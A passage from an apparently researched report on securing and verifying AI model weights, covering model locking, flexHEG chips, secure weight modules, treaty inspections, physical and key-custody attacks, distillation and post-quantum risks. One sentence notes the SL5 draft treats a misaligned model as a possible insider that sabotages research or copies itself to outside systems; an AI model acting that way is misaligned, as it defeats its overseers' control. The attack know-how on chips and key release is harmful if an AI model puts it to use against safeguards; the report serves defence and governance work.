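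Attackers could also alter devices at the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing about one finished device in a thousand. If an attacker slips 1,000 altered devices into production, the chance that the testers pick at least one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. That is a useful deterrent to a state planning a secret training run, which needs many chips. But extracting a model may take only one altered device, which the testers would have a 0.1% chance of picking. Other safeguards would help, such as assigning devices to customers at random so that the attacker cannot count on receiving the altered one.

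### Model locking, step by step

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) contains the most direct proposal for locked weights under international control. It proposes that states be able to halt AI training above a set amount of computation. One of its tools is model locking, an idea it credits to the 2024 flexHEG report. Researchers could train and test a model, but an outside body would decide whether anyone may deploy it.

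1. Regulators require large or high-risk training runs to use chips with the lock. Manufacturers build these chips with a secure processor that controls everything entering and leaving the GPU.

2. The chips encrypt the weights during training, so the finished model is unusable without a decryption key.

3. A large model is spread over many chips, each of which holds a piece called a shard. The secure processor encrypts every shard by default before it leaves the chip.

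4. Researchers use the model inside the authorised environment, where they can continue to train and evaluate it. A copy that someone takes elsewhere does not run.

5. An oversight body assesses the model's risks and decides whether to grant a key. It could be a national regulator, a treaty organisation or a group of safety evaluators, and the rules could require several parties to approve together.

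6. Auditors visit training facilities to confirm that high-risk projects use the locking hardware. Overseers also watch what known developers release, since the unapproved release of a locked model would be a clear breach.

The proposal does not specify what granting a key in step 5 means. Al Ramiah and colleagues say that only authorised chips could decrypt the model, but also that a key would let the developer use the model outside authorised environments. The oversight body keeps some control over where the model runs if it seals the key to a list of approved chips. If it gives the key to the developer instead, the developer can decrypt the file once and keep the plaintext, and the body can never withdraw its approval.

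According to Al Ramiah and colleagues, locking weights can delay or prevent deployment, but its main limit is that it does not stop a developer from misusing the model inside its own facility. They therefore want states to combine locking with measures that apply before the weights exist, such as a cap on training computation.

This limit matters most for the most advanced developers. A developer that keeps its best model for internal research, like the one in the draft SL5 standard, could train a locked model, use it in the authorised environment and never ask for a key. The oversight body could also restrict what the developer does inside that environment, but it would then be regulating computation, and locking the weights would add little.

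The audits in step 6 could also miss a model. Auditors can confirm which chips a facility contains, but a developer could secretly train a model on ordinary chips elsewhere and have its weights in an ordinary, readable file. Watching public releases would not expose that model if the developer used it only in secret.

Al Ramiah and colleagues rate model locking as difficult to implement but highly tamper-resistant if the hardware is secure. They cite an estimate of one to five years of research from Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). The estimate does not include the time needed afterwards for manufacturers to put the lock into new chips and for states to agree to use them.

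### Recording weights without locking them

Shavit's scheme also puts special firmware on AI chips, but the firmware only records the model weights. It briefly freezes the chip at random moments and copies the weights in the chip's memory to storage that the owner controls. The timing has to be unpredictable, or the owner could swap in false weights just before each copy. The firmware also computes a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that matches only those exact values. The chip either stores this hash or signs it and sends it to a server that the inspectors trust.

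Later, inspectors choose a random sample of chips and read the hashes. For each hash, the owner must supply a training transcript consisting of the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. The two sides then check that this training would have produced the recorded weights, using methods meant to keep the transcript's contents secret. If the check succeeds, the inspectors can find out, for example, how much computation the run used or whether the data included code for cyberattacks.

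The owner has a readable model throughout and can copy it or run it anywhere. The stored snapshots also give a thief more copies to target. Shavit acknowledges that others can copy the weights of an illegally trained model without detection and run them on consumer GPUs, which is outside the scope of what the scheme tries to prevent.

Recording and locking also cope very differently with physical attacks. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its attestation and its signed firmware, and relies on inspectors to find the damage afterwards. This can work because a large training run leaves evidence on many chips. If a share q of the owner's chips carry such evidence, the chance that n random inspections find at least one of them is

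1 − (1 − q)^n

In one of Shavit's examples, an owner has 100,000 H100s and uses about 4,000 of them for a year on a run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations. Some of those chips will not have taken a snapshot in a given month, so a randomly chosen chip has about a 3.8% chance of showing evidence of the run. Inspecting 60 chips a year then gives a 90% chance of catching the run. If the owner instead opens a single chip to extract a locked model, the chance per inspection falls to one in 100,000, and the same 60 inspections have a 0.06% chance of finding that chip. To reach 90%, inspectors would have to examine about 90,000 chips.

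As with flexHEG's enclosures, evidence of tampering would come too late to protect the weights, but it could expose the state to retaliation.

### Later proposals verify chips and training

Most later work on verification followed Shavit in checking what chips do. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the report by Scher and Thiergart covers three policy goals: tracking where AI chips are, verifying that they are not doing large-scale training, and certifying the results of model evaluations. States could pursue all three without locking any weights.

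Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that many of the ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, but argue that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often replace them. This works well for verifying claims about chips, which inspectors can count and watch, but less well for claims about files, because an inspector with full access to a data centre still cannot see a copy of the weights on a drive in another city.

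Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure signals such as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

The layer built into chips uses confidential computing, the same technology that protects encrypted weights on commercial hardware, to help chips keep reliable logs of their work for confidential analysis. Baker and colleagues mention "compliance-locked" chips, but as a way to account for what known clusters compute. Model locking would fall under their caution about verification tools that can also be used for enforcement. They suggest that several parties should have to approve the use of any such tool.

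Baker and colleagues' methods cover the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. A few servers running a copied model would fall below that scale. Even at that scale, they think a state could probably get around the chip features, network devices and sensors until researchers make substantial progress.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres, together with a separate data centre that both sides have checked and that can analyse sensitive information privately. This approach also verifies claims about models while leaving the weights readable to their owner. According to the paper, states could, with serious effort, verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years, but detailed rules for mobile devices, especially weapons, would meet far more political resistance. A lock that works only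 in data centres would also leave mobile devices uncovered, because a state could load a readable copy of a smaller model into a drone that inspectors are not allowed to open.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would let existing AI services continue while inspectors verified that the chips did no prohibited training. If inspectors could not verify this, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. The treaty's Executive Council could also disable such chips remotely. These measures apply only to the chips, so the weights would remain on disk and could still be used on other machines.

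In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sorted the policies in eight proposals under three tasks: stopping monitored facilities from breaking the rules, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. None of these categories covers model locking, even though the eight include the *Pause Button* proposal, which shares an author with *How to Catch a GPU*. The omission is probably due to their method, which was to ask who has enough computing capacity to violate an agreement, whereas a lock is most useful against people who have little capacity and a copy of someone else's model.

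Another review, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), classified 20 hardware mechanisms by feasibility. The mechanisms most needed for treaty verification, such as on-chip metering and proof of training, were still in research and development. States therefore could not yet rely on hardware even to verify how a model was trained, which is the easier task, judging by Shavit's sampling.

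### A wall around approved devices

Aarne and Petrie give locked weights a larger role in an agreement than the other verification proposals do. They suggest that flexHEG chips in the main AI data centres could guarantee that the weights of powerful models never move to unapproved devices. This would create a "logical wall" around a group of trusted machines, so that nobody could take a model outside to run it in breach of the rules or to remove its safeguards by further training.

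Locking weights to attested chips only contains models that developers trained on those chips. Aarne and Petrie therefore say that states would also need evidence, from sources other than those chips, that no large training runs were taking place elsewhere. The chip checks in proposals that don't lock weights could provide some of this evidence, so an agreement could use both methods.

Locking has one clear advantage over verification when a state leaves the agreement. A state that has agreed only to verification can stop cooperating at any time and keep working copies of its models. A locked model would stay locked, because the chips enforce the rule until the parties who control the updates change it. However, the departing state would still have the devices on its territory, and Aarne and Petrie do not expect the first enclosures to be perfectly tamper-proof, so the lock would mainly give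 other states time to respond.

Locked weights could also make it easier for states to share a model. In Aarne and Petrie's proposal, a leading state sends an encrypted model to another state's flexHEG devices. The recipient can use it in complete privacy but cannot extract the weights or remove the safeguards. The leading state cannot take the model back, whereas the lease that the Future of Life Institute tested in 2023 gave the owner an off-switch. Permanent access is more reassuring to a state that fears falling behind, because its rival cannot cut it off in a crisis.

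Aarne and Petrie also argue that locked weights would probably allow an agreement to exempt consumer GPUs. Criminals could still run AI on these chips, but would be unlikely to get the weights of a powerful model. This argument depends on every device that holds the weights being secure, because after one successful extraction, the exempt chips could be used to run the stolen model.

### Secure weight modules as evidence for a treaty

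The secure weight module was first proposed as a defence against theft. In 2026 Gekker and colleagues added, in a single sentence, that it could support multilateral verification, because hardware custody of weights offers "a basis for verifiable commitments about model deployment and access". They cite Nevo's essay for this, but the essay sets out an American security programme and does not discuss agreements between states. There is not yet a design for using the module in multilateral verification.

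The appeal of locked weights is that a module could prove its identity to a rival state remotely, and the rival would then know that the model inside cannot leave the module. This offers reassurance about more than that one device only if several premises are true.

- The devices are genuine. Gekker and colleagues want outside parties to be able to verify a module by remote attestation before anyone loads weights into it. Attestation ultimately relies on whoever certifies the devices. If that is a company in the state under inspection, its government could order it to certify a module that looks correct and secretly exports the weights.

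- Nobody kept a plaintext copy. The proposed module is built to run finished models, so the weights have to come from other hardware, where someone trained them. The module's attestation begins when the weights arrive and cannot show what happened to them earlier.

- The keys are honest. Someone has to generate the key that protects the weights on their way into the module. If that party keeps the key and the encrypted file, it can decrypt the model elsewhere. Gekker and colleagues say that the choice of who generates, holds and replaces the keys has significant policy implications, and that designers must address it early.

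The rival would also need to know which model the module holds, because a state could seal last year's model in it and keep this year's in an ordinary data centre. Shavit's records might help. If inspectors had already verified a training run and recorded a hash of the final weights, the module could report the hash of the weights it holds, which should match the recorded one. But developers often compress or adjust a model before deploying it, which changes the hash, so inspectors would have to verify those steps too.

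Model locking could support the second premise. Chips that encrypt weights from the start of training could seal the finished model directly for a particular module, leaving no plaintext copy in between. Both the chips and the module would have to be trustworthy, and neither is available yet.

### Does a locked copy mean that no usable copy exists?

If all of those premises hold for one module at the moment of inspection, the rival knows only that this copy of the model is locked. The state may still be able to use the model freely, because it may have another copy.

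Supporters of AI agreements often compare them to nuclear safeguards, and both Shavit and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* use the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model. The comparison works fairly well for chips. Like uranium, they are physical objects that come from a small number of facilities, and an inspector can notice if some have been diverted. It works less well for weights, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so an inspector can't detect the copying by counting the locked copies.

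A usable copy could come from several places, and the rival would need different evidence to rule out each one.

| Source of a usable copy | What the rival would have to verify |
|---|---|
| A file that someone saved before the lock took effect | The chips encrypted the weights from the start of training |
| A second training run on ordinary chips | No large training run took place outside the approved hardware |
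| A device that someone opened | Every device that held the model is intact, or erased its secrets in time |
| A copied key | The hardware generated the key and never released it |
| An imitation trained on the locked model's answers | Users could not collect enough answers, or could not train on them |

If the rival could verify every row, the conclusion would follow, but it would rest on what the rival knew about all the relevant chips, keys and training runs, and very little on the locked copy itself. Even a perfect system would cover only models trained after it started. Developers already have readable files of today's models, and a state cannot prove that it has deleted every one.

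A hidden copy in use would be difficult to find. A one-terabyte model fits on about 16 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. A secret installation could therefore be about 600 times smaller than the sites satellites reliably detect. They also cite a survey by the research group Epoch AI, which located facilities housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The survey relied on public sources and looked only for large sites. Intelligence agencies could presumably find more, but they might still miss an installation of 16 chips.

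The inference is much safer for a state that did not train the model. When one state shares a locked model with another, the borrower has never had a plaintext file or the key. The first and fourth rows of the table therefore do not apply to it, and a second training run would give it a different model. The borrower could still open a device or train an imitation. A lender can thus infer a good deal from locked weights about what a borrower can do with a model, but a rival can infer much less about the state that made it.

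## Which attackers each proposal assumes

Stopping someone who breaks into a server over the internet takes different defences from stopping someone who owns a chip and can open it in private, even if both want the same weights. Oesch and colleagues argue that a meaningful security claim specifies the attacker's budget: the number of queries or measurements, the time and equipment, and the number of captured devices. The draft SL5 standard comes closest to this, since it is designed for an attacker with the people, time and money of OC5, RAND's top class. Most of the other proposals only describe who the attacker is.

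RAND classifies attackers mainly by their resources, while Oesch and colleagues classify them by their access. One attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, and another controls the software outside the protected area. A third has the device and can measure its power use or emissions, and a fourth can open the chip in a laboratory. Access explains more of the differences between the proposals, because a modestly funded company that owns a chip can try physical attacks that a rich intruder on the network cannot.

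The table compares four proposals, and each column heading gives the source for the entries below it. "Stopped" and "slowed" describe what the design should achieve if engineers build it correctly. "Not stated" means the source leaves unclear whether the design covers that attacker.

| Attacker | Confidential inference: Pattern Labs and Anthropic | Weight Custody Manifest: Pogorelec | SL5 draft: Thiergart and colleagues | FlexHEG: Petrie and Aarne |
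|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote intruder | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Malicious cloud operator | Stopped, if the operator does not run the key service | Stopped, short of a physical attack | Stopped | Not stated |
| Developer's insider | Slowed | Not stated | Slowed | Slowed |
| Owner with physical possession | Not stated | Slowed | Out of scope | Slowed |
| Compromised chip maker | Not stated | Not stated | Slowed | Slowed |
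| State with years to work | Not stated | Not stated | Stopped, "plausibly" | Slowed |

The secure weight module and RAND's secure inference data centre are also meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. Model locking would depend on hardware much like flexHEG's, so its lock would face similar attackers.

The proposals differ least on the remote intruder, who gets only ciphertext. A cloud operator is harder to stop because it keeps administrative control of its service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that even an operator with no access to a customer's data can usually shut down, duplicate or reconfigure the customer's machines. Amazon designed its Nitro System to prevent all operator access and had a third party check the design, but such controls are generally hard for outsiders to verify.

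An insider who controls the developer's key release policy does not need to attack any hardware, and an outside attacker can recruit or deceive that person. For dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest denying even the developer direct access to the weights from the start of training. Thiergart and colleagues add five levels of staff vetting and require people to work in pairs in the most sensitive areas. They are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

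The draft also counts AI models as possible insiders, since a misaligned model might sabotage research or try to copy itself to outside systems. Many of the defences against states would also help against such a model, but the draft has no measures specifically for this threat.

A compromised chip maker is a problem for every design that relies on the maker's certificates. The SL5 draft requires vetted suppliers and inspections, and its design connects sites through two network encryptors in series, each from a different supplier, so a flaw in one leaves the other intact. A developer cannot protect accelerators this way, because an accelerator has to read the weights in plaintext, and adding a second brand would give attackers another place to look for them.

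Petrie and Aarne worry that states will help design the hardware meant to restrain them, and could build a subtle weakness into an enclosure or interlock. They say such flaws "may be highly difficult to confidently protect against". A state might also hide a backdoor that disables a rival's accelerators or causes unpredictable errors in their work, as the Stuxnet computer worm did to Iranian uranium centrifuges.

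### Who has the chips

The proposals differ mainly in whether the party that has the chips wants the protection to work. A developer running its own data centre does, so it can use guards and walls to compensate for weaknesses in the chips' security. The SL5 draft would require entry vestibules that stop one person from following another in, shielded racks, and a ban on working alone near the most sensitive machines. An intruder would have to get past all of this before touching a chip, and might then have only minutes with it.

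The draft assumes the owner is trustworthy enough for the developer's own chief security officer, or a site security manager, to certify the building. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Such a certificate would provide very little assurance in an agreement between rivals, because the person signing it would work for the party under suspicion.

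A governance chip may sit in a building that belongs to the company or state it restrains. This owner is the potential attacker, and its guards may keep inspectors out. It can study a chip for years and may be willing to ruin some. Suppose each attempt to open a device has a 1% chance of success and otherwise destroys it. A thief with one stolen device has a 1% chance of getting the weights, while an owner who sacrifices up to 100 devices holding the same model has a 63% chance.

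An owner can tamper with its chips more freely if it doesn't need to hide the attempt. According to Petrie and Aarne, a company deceiving its regulator would probably involve only a few trusted employees, since any of them might report it. It would also have to tamper in ways that are hard to detect, or limit itself to a few chips that it could plausibly claim were lost. They describe Volkswagen's emissions fraud, which involved dozens of employees, as one of the larger known deceptions of this kind. A state could assign hundreds of specialists to a secret operation. If it broke an agreement openly, it could use thousands and would not need to account for the damaged chips.

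Petrie and Aarne want flexHEG to make evasion not worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances, but they do not expect it to withstand every attack. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the Confidential Computing Consortium applies a similar test to commercial products, under which reading protected data should not be "an economically or logically viable attack".

This test is easier to meet for limits on computation than for weights. Even a moderate cost per chip adds up when an attacker must bypass the limits on thousands of chips, but a frontier model can be worth far more than the equipment needed to open one device and extract the weights.

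Petrie and Aarne compare their approach to the Biological Weapons Convention, which they say made secret violations harder without perfect verification. The comparison gives their case little support, because the convention has no inspection system of its own and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years after joining.

A less demanding option for a flexHEG system is to authenticate a random sample of the data blocks sent between devices instead of encrypting all the traffic. This could work against one attacker and fail against another. If the system checked 1% of the blocks, an owner who altered 300 would have only about a 5% chance of escaping detection, which might deter someone from falsifying the record of a training run. But the traffic would no longer be confidential, so anyone who tapped the cable could read the weights without altering any blocks.

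Either a company or a government could have physical possession of the hardware it wants to attack. OPAQUE designed the Weight Custody Manifest for models installed on a customer's premises, which face much the same physical problem as a governance chip because the potential attacker has the hardware. Most customers, however, have fewer resources than a state and more to lose from a lawsuit.

### Physical attacks on commercial chips

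Commercial protections are not designed to stop an owner who can attack the hardware in a laboratory. Thiergart and colleagues say that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list physical access among the risks inherent in confidential computing and say that some of these risks may be out of scope, but they do not specify which.

Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a manufacturer whose main customers are cloud companies with guarded buildings. But it leaves physical defence to whoever runs the building, which is a serious gap if they are the attacker.

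Researchers have physically defeated the protections on current confidential computing chips, and Pogorelec calls such attacks "real and documented". Oesch and colleagues say that trusted execution environments (TEEs) provide no isolation against attacks that exploit the physics of a device. They cite two older attacks, CLKSCREW and Plundervolt, which broke Arm's TrustZone and Intel's SGX respectively by causing processor errors. These results apply to particular products and do not prove that a current GPU would fail in the same way, but they do mean that a developer should ask which physical attacks a manufacturer has tested and which it has ruled out of scope.

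Attackers can trigger some of these faults through software, so restricting physical access to a machine does not eliminate the danger. A developer still has to install security updates and limit what untrusted programs can control.

An attacker who extracts a chip's signing key could use it to pass off a computer with no protection as a genuine TEE and receive the decryption key, because the signatures would look valid. Whoever holds the decryption key could refuse that chip after learning of the theft, but the attacker might already have the weights.

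The damage from an extracted chip key depends on the key holder's policy. If the key holder accepts any genuine chip of a certain model, an attacker can buy one, extract its key in private and use it to request weights stored anywhere in the world. If the key holder accepts only listed chips in the developer's own data centre, the attacker has to reach one of those. A developer can also refuse requests from outside the building's network. Guards and a short list of accepted chips therefore make this kind of theft much harder without improving the chip itself.

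Designers can build resistance to physical attacks into the circuits, but this may make them much larger or slower. One technique, called masking, splits each secret value into random parts so that no single measurement reveals it. Oesch and colleagues cite masked neural network designs that scored 4.7 to 5.4 times as high as unprotected versions on a combined measure of chip area and delay. If a large accelerator had similar overhead, the secure weight module could not stay within its suggested limit of a 10% performance loss. Its designers would probably have to rely more on shielding and a strong enclosure.

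Oesch and colleagues warn that an attacker may be able to shut down a device at a critical moment by deliberately triggering its enclosure's tamper response. If a data centre's accelerators destroyed themselves when disturbed, a saboteur could cause great damage without stealing anything.

### Distillation through permitted queries

An attacker can imitate a model by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation, without an approved chip, a key or a copy of the weights. This limits the protection every proposal can offer, because each has to let someone use the model.

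Thiergart and colleagues treat outputs as assets to protect because an adversary could use them to distil or reverse-engineer a model. Protecting outputs is easier in their draft's main use case, internal research on an isolated network, because a developer with no outside users has fewer people to watch. An insider who can query the model all day may still collect a large set of outputs, though moving it out of the building would be difficult.

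Limits on outgoing data do not stop an attacker from training an imitation of a model on the answers from a public service. Suppose a developer sets the limit so that a one-terabyte model would take a year to leak. The service can still send out a terabyte of answers in that year, or about 250 billion tokens at four bytes each, which is far more text than developers normally use to fine-tune a model. The limit protects the weights because a thief needs nearly all of them, whereas an imitator can learn something from each answer.

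Developers can counter distillation by limiting each customer's queries and looking for suspicious patterns, but they cannot read prompts and answers if a confidential inference service hides them from everyone except the user and the model. They could instead run an automatic check inside the TEE, if users accepted the check and could audit it. When a model runs on a customer's premises, the developer may not even know how many queries the customer makes unless the approved program reports the number.

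An imitation may be weaker than the original model, especially on tasks that the collected answers do not cover, so binding still prevents the thief from getting the complete model. But a partial copy can still help with further attacks. Oesch and colleagues explain that inputs designed to fool a stand-in model often fool other models built for the same task. An attacker can therefore practise on the imitation and then use what works against the protected system.

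The weaker copy may also defeat the lock's purpose for a regulator or treaty body, because its weights are an ordinary file that its owner can run on any suitable chip. Preventing this requires control over who may query the original or who may train new models, which encrypting the original's weights does not provide.

### Encrypted weights stolen now and decrypted later

The other limit that possession does not explain is the theft of encrypted weights to decrypt later, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "harvest now, decrypt later". Intelligence services also do this with other kinds of data. The US National Security Agency says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they can, according to Matishak and Martin in *Feds* (2026).

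Whether a thief can decrypt recorded weights depends on which part of the encryption fails. The weights are encrypted with a symmetric cipher, usually AES, which uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt. Attested key release then encrypts that key with the receiving machine's public key. This step, called key wrapping, is a form of key establishment. A thief who recorded both the wrapped key and the encrypted weights could attack the wrapping instead of AES.

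A sufficiently large quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the public-key methods that most systems have used to deliver keys. It would weaken a well-designed symmetric cipher much less, because the best general quantum search only reduces the number of steps to about its square root. A 256-bit key would still take roughly 2^128 steps, which is far out of reach. In a draft on the transition to post-quantum cryptography, which the standards body NAESB has reproduced, NIST (2024) wrote that its symmetric standards are "significantly less vulnerable" to known quantum attacks than its older public-key ones. The final report by Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026), *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, accordingly concentrates on replacing digital signatures and key establishment.

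The main replacement for key establishment is ML-KEM, whose security rests on mathematical problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks some lattice problems much faster than earlier methods once the problems are large enough. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a review by a panel of cryptographers, found that at the sizes of ML-KEM people use, the algorithm needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest version, so guessing the 256-bit weight key directly would take far less computation than using this algorithm.

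The speed-up appears as each structured block of the lattice gets larger. ML-KEM keeps the block size at 256 and gains strength by adding blocks, so the result matters more for long-term confidence in the mathematics than for the security of today's keys. CIRG expects the attack to improve but does not know whether the improvements will make the standards easier to break. Anthropic reported no better attack on mainstream lattice systems using ordinary computers.

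On 3 December 2026, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards. It also told organisations to move to them faster, starting with high-risk and critical systems. Keys wrapped with RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography are still the greater danger for a developer, because breaking that encryption takes far fewer quantum resources than the new lattice attack does.

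The older methods are in more doubt than they were a few months earlier. On 2 December, US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin say it was unclear whether the statement referred to Anthropic's lattice work. The agencies did not name the affected systems, so a developer cannot tell from the statement whether its own key wrapping is affected.

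Replacing a broken method protects future deliveries but not messages that a thief has already recorded. Changing the weight key does not help either, because the old key still opens the stolen file. CIRG recommends hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics so that an attacker must break them all. Pairing ML-KEM with an elliptic curve would guard against a new attack on ML-KEM that runs on ordinary computers, but not against a large quantum computer that could break ML-KEM, because it would break the elliptic curve too.

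A failure of digital signatures would do less damage to stored weights than a failure of key establishment. The key holder checks attestation signatures when it releases a key, so an attacker who learns to forge them in 2035 cannot change what a key holder accepted in 2026. The attacker could deceive a key holder that still answers requests, but a developer can switch off the key service for a retired model. US government deadlines also put key establishment first, requiring the government's most important systems to change their key-establishment methods by 2030 and their signatures by 2031.

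Hardware can make it difficult to switch to quantum-resistant cryptography. Tessera, the design for small devices, depends on an RSA key fused into the chip, which a software update cannot replace. The sealed package also stays on the device, where a thief can copy it. The National Security Agency warns that buying equipment without quantum-resistant protection could lead to "costly hardware replacement".

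RAND's strict condition for SL4 is that the key be generated and stored only inside the TEE. No wrapped key would then cross the network, and a thief could attack only the symmetric ciphertext. However, if the developer trained the model elsewhere and sent it to the TEE over a connection set up with a vulnerable public-key method, a recording of that connection would be as useful to the thief as the wrapped key. Training inside the TEE would avoid the transfer.

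A stolen model also loses commercial value over time. One stolen in 2026 and decrypted ten years later will probably be worth little, since newer models will have overtaken it. It could still be dangerous if it could provide instructions for making a weapon that people still could not defend against.

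## Who holds the keys

Whoever can unlock a model's weights, or refuse to, has power over everyone who wants to use the model. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a scheme for governing AI agents with expiring hardware licences, treats the holder of the licence-signing key as the governing authority. It calls the choice of holder a basic trust assumption, "not an implementation detail". The same applies to locked weights, except that more than one key matters. As many as four parties may have a say in whether a chip receives a readable model, although proposals often refer to a single key holder.

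### Four separate powers

Suppose a developer wants to run its model on a partner's H100s in Norway. Four things have to happen, and a different organisation could be responsible for each:

- Someone certifies that the chip is genuine. NVIDIA does this by signing a certificate for the identity key inside each H100.
- Someone approves the chip's firmware. NVIDIA does this too, by signing each version.
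- Someone sets the release policy, which says which chips, firmware versions and programs may receive the weights. Here it would be the developer.
- Someone releases the weight key after checking the chip's attestation against the policy. This could be a key service run by the developer, the cloud provider or another company.

A party that abuses a single one of these powers may be able to get the weights. A dishonest certifier can vouch for an ordinary server that imitates an H100. A dishonest firmware approver can sign a version that exposes the contents of memory. Whoever sets the policy can add their own machine to the list of approved machines, and whoever releases the key can keep a copy of it.

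Giving each power to a different organisation can make theft easier if compromising any one of them is enough to steal the model. If an attacker has an independent 5% chance of compromising each of four organisations, the chance of success is 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19%. If a single organisation held all four powers, the attacker's chance would be 5%, but nobody could stop that organisation from unlocking the model for itself.

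Separation helps when one party can check another. If the release policy lists the public keys of 200 chips, a false certificate for a 201st is useless. To impersonate a listed chip, the chip maker would need that chip's private key, which it might have if it generated the keys outside the chips and kept copies. The key service can also refuse new firmware until an independent reviewer has examined it. Comparing the firmware's hash with a list supplied by the chip maker shows only that the maker approved it.

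Each of the four parties can also block a legitimate user. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of a reference design for confidential AI services, points out that the company running the machines can do so too.

### What the proposals specify

The table shows who would have each power. "Implied" means the proposal relies on a company's existing hardware without discussing that company's role. The table omits the SL5 draft and RAND's inference data centre because they mainly concern sites where one organisation controls access.

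| Proposal | Certifies the chip | Approves firmware | Sets release policy | Releases weight key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leased model: Future of Life Institute | Intel (implied) | Intel (implied) | Model's owner | Not specified |
| RAND's SL4 conditions | Not specified | Not specified | Developer | Nobody, since the key stays in the TEE |
| Confidential inference: Pattern Labs and Anthropic | Service provider guarantees the hardware's root of trust | Not specified | Model owner | Cloud key service, owner's key service or the TEE |
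| Reference design: NVIDIA | Chip maker (implied) | Chip maker (implied); the key-release authority decides which versions to accept | Model provider | Key-release authority |
| Weight Custody Manifest | Chip maker (implied) | Not specified | Developer | Key broker |
| Secure weight module: Gekker and colleagues | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| FlexHEG under a treaty: Aarne and Petrie | Not specified | A group of states | The same states, through rules in the firmware | The chips, automatically |
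| Model locking: Al Ramiah and colleagues | Not specified | Not specified | Oversight body | Oversight body |

Most of the gaps are in the first two columns. NVIDIA lists seven parties to a confidential AI service, from the model provider to the end user, and what each can be trusted with, but it does not include the chip maker.

In practice the chip maker usually has both of those powers. Gekker and colleagues write that key management in TEE-based systems "defaults to the hardware vendor". They add that secure weight modules "may require a different trust model", but do not say what it should be. The default describes attestation keys better than weight keys, because a developer using today's chips can already keep the weight key in its own service. But that service still relies on the vendor's certificates to decide where to send the key.

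A state would find this default hard to accept if the vendor were based in a rival country. For the secure weight module, several organisations could instead certify each device, or each customer could install its own root key before loading any weights. Installing a key would give the customer control over later updates but would not verify that the hardware was trustworthy when it arrived.

### Developers and cloud providers

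The developer is the obvious choice to hold the keys if the aim is to prevent theft. It loses the most if someone steals the model, knows which machines should be running the model, and can change the policy within minutes of discovering a flaw.

In its statement on security for its partnerships with foreign governments, OpenAI claims the power to set release policy. It says that no individual or entity will gain access to its systems, intellectual property or models "without our direct approval". It also plans to review each new model before deployment, because some may be too risky for certain environments. The statement does not specify who would hold the keys in a partner country's data centre or whose hardware would enforce OpenAI's decision. OpenAI also says it is working with the US agencies that oversee export controls, so its approval alone may not be enough.

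A partner country has to trust OpenAI to keep approving its access. A regulator's concern is that a developer holding the key can unlock the model for itself. Denying the developer direct access to its own weights, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest for dangerous models, would protect against a dishonest employee, but not against the company's managers if they could rewrite the release policy. To prevent this, someone outside the company would have to approve changes to both the policy and the program that handles the weights. NVIDIA says its design does not protect against a malicious software image supplied by the model provider.

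A cloud provider can offer reliability because it already runs key services around the clock in many countries. A customer may also prefer that the key be held by a provider that serves many developers, rather than by one developer that controls the customer's access. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, so a developer might be giving its key to a competitor. Amazon also designs the security hardware in its Nitro System, so a developer that used both Nitro and Amazon's key service would depend on one company for certification, firmware and key release.

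"The provider" can also mean any of several companies. Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes an encrypted version of its hosted AI service, distinguishes between the infrastructure provider, the model provider, and Cohere, which operates the service. The infrastructure provider supplies the machines and could normally read anything in their memory. A contract that gives "the provider" custody of a key should specify which company that is.

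An independent key-release company would avoid some of these conflicts of interest, but it would hold keys for many developers, which would make it an attractive target. NVIDIA's design gives the key-release authority no administrative access to the host machines by default, so a rogue employee of the authority could not also alter the server. But the design does not protect against a compromised key-release administrator.

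### Chip makers

A chip maker can tell better than anyone else whether a device is genuine, because it knows which chips it made and can revoke the certificate of any chip whose key has leaked. Any proposal that uses commercial accelerators needs this information, so the chip maker will probably keep the power to certify even if it loses its other powers.

Nvidia could certify a false device, perhaps under a secret government order, by issuing an H100 certificate for a key it had generated on an ordinary server. A key service that accepts any genuine H100 would then send that server the key that decrypts the weights. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) argues more generally that attestation shifts trust but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to trust the vendor's endorsements and the independence of whoever checks the evidence.

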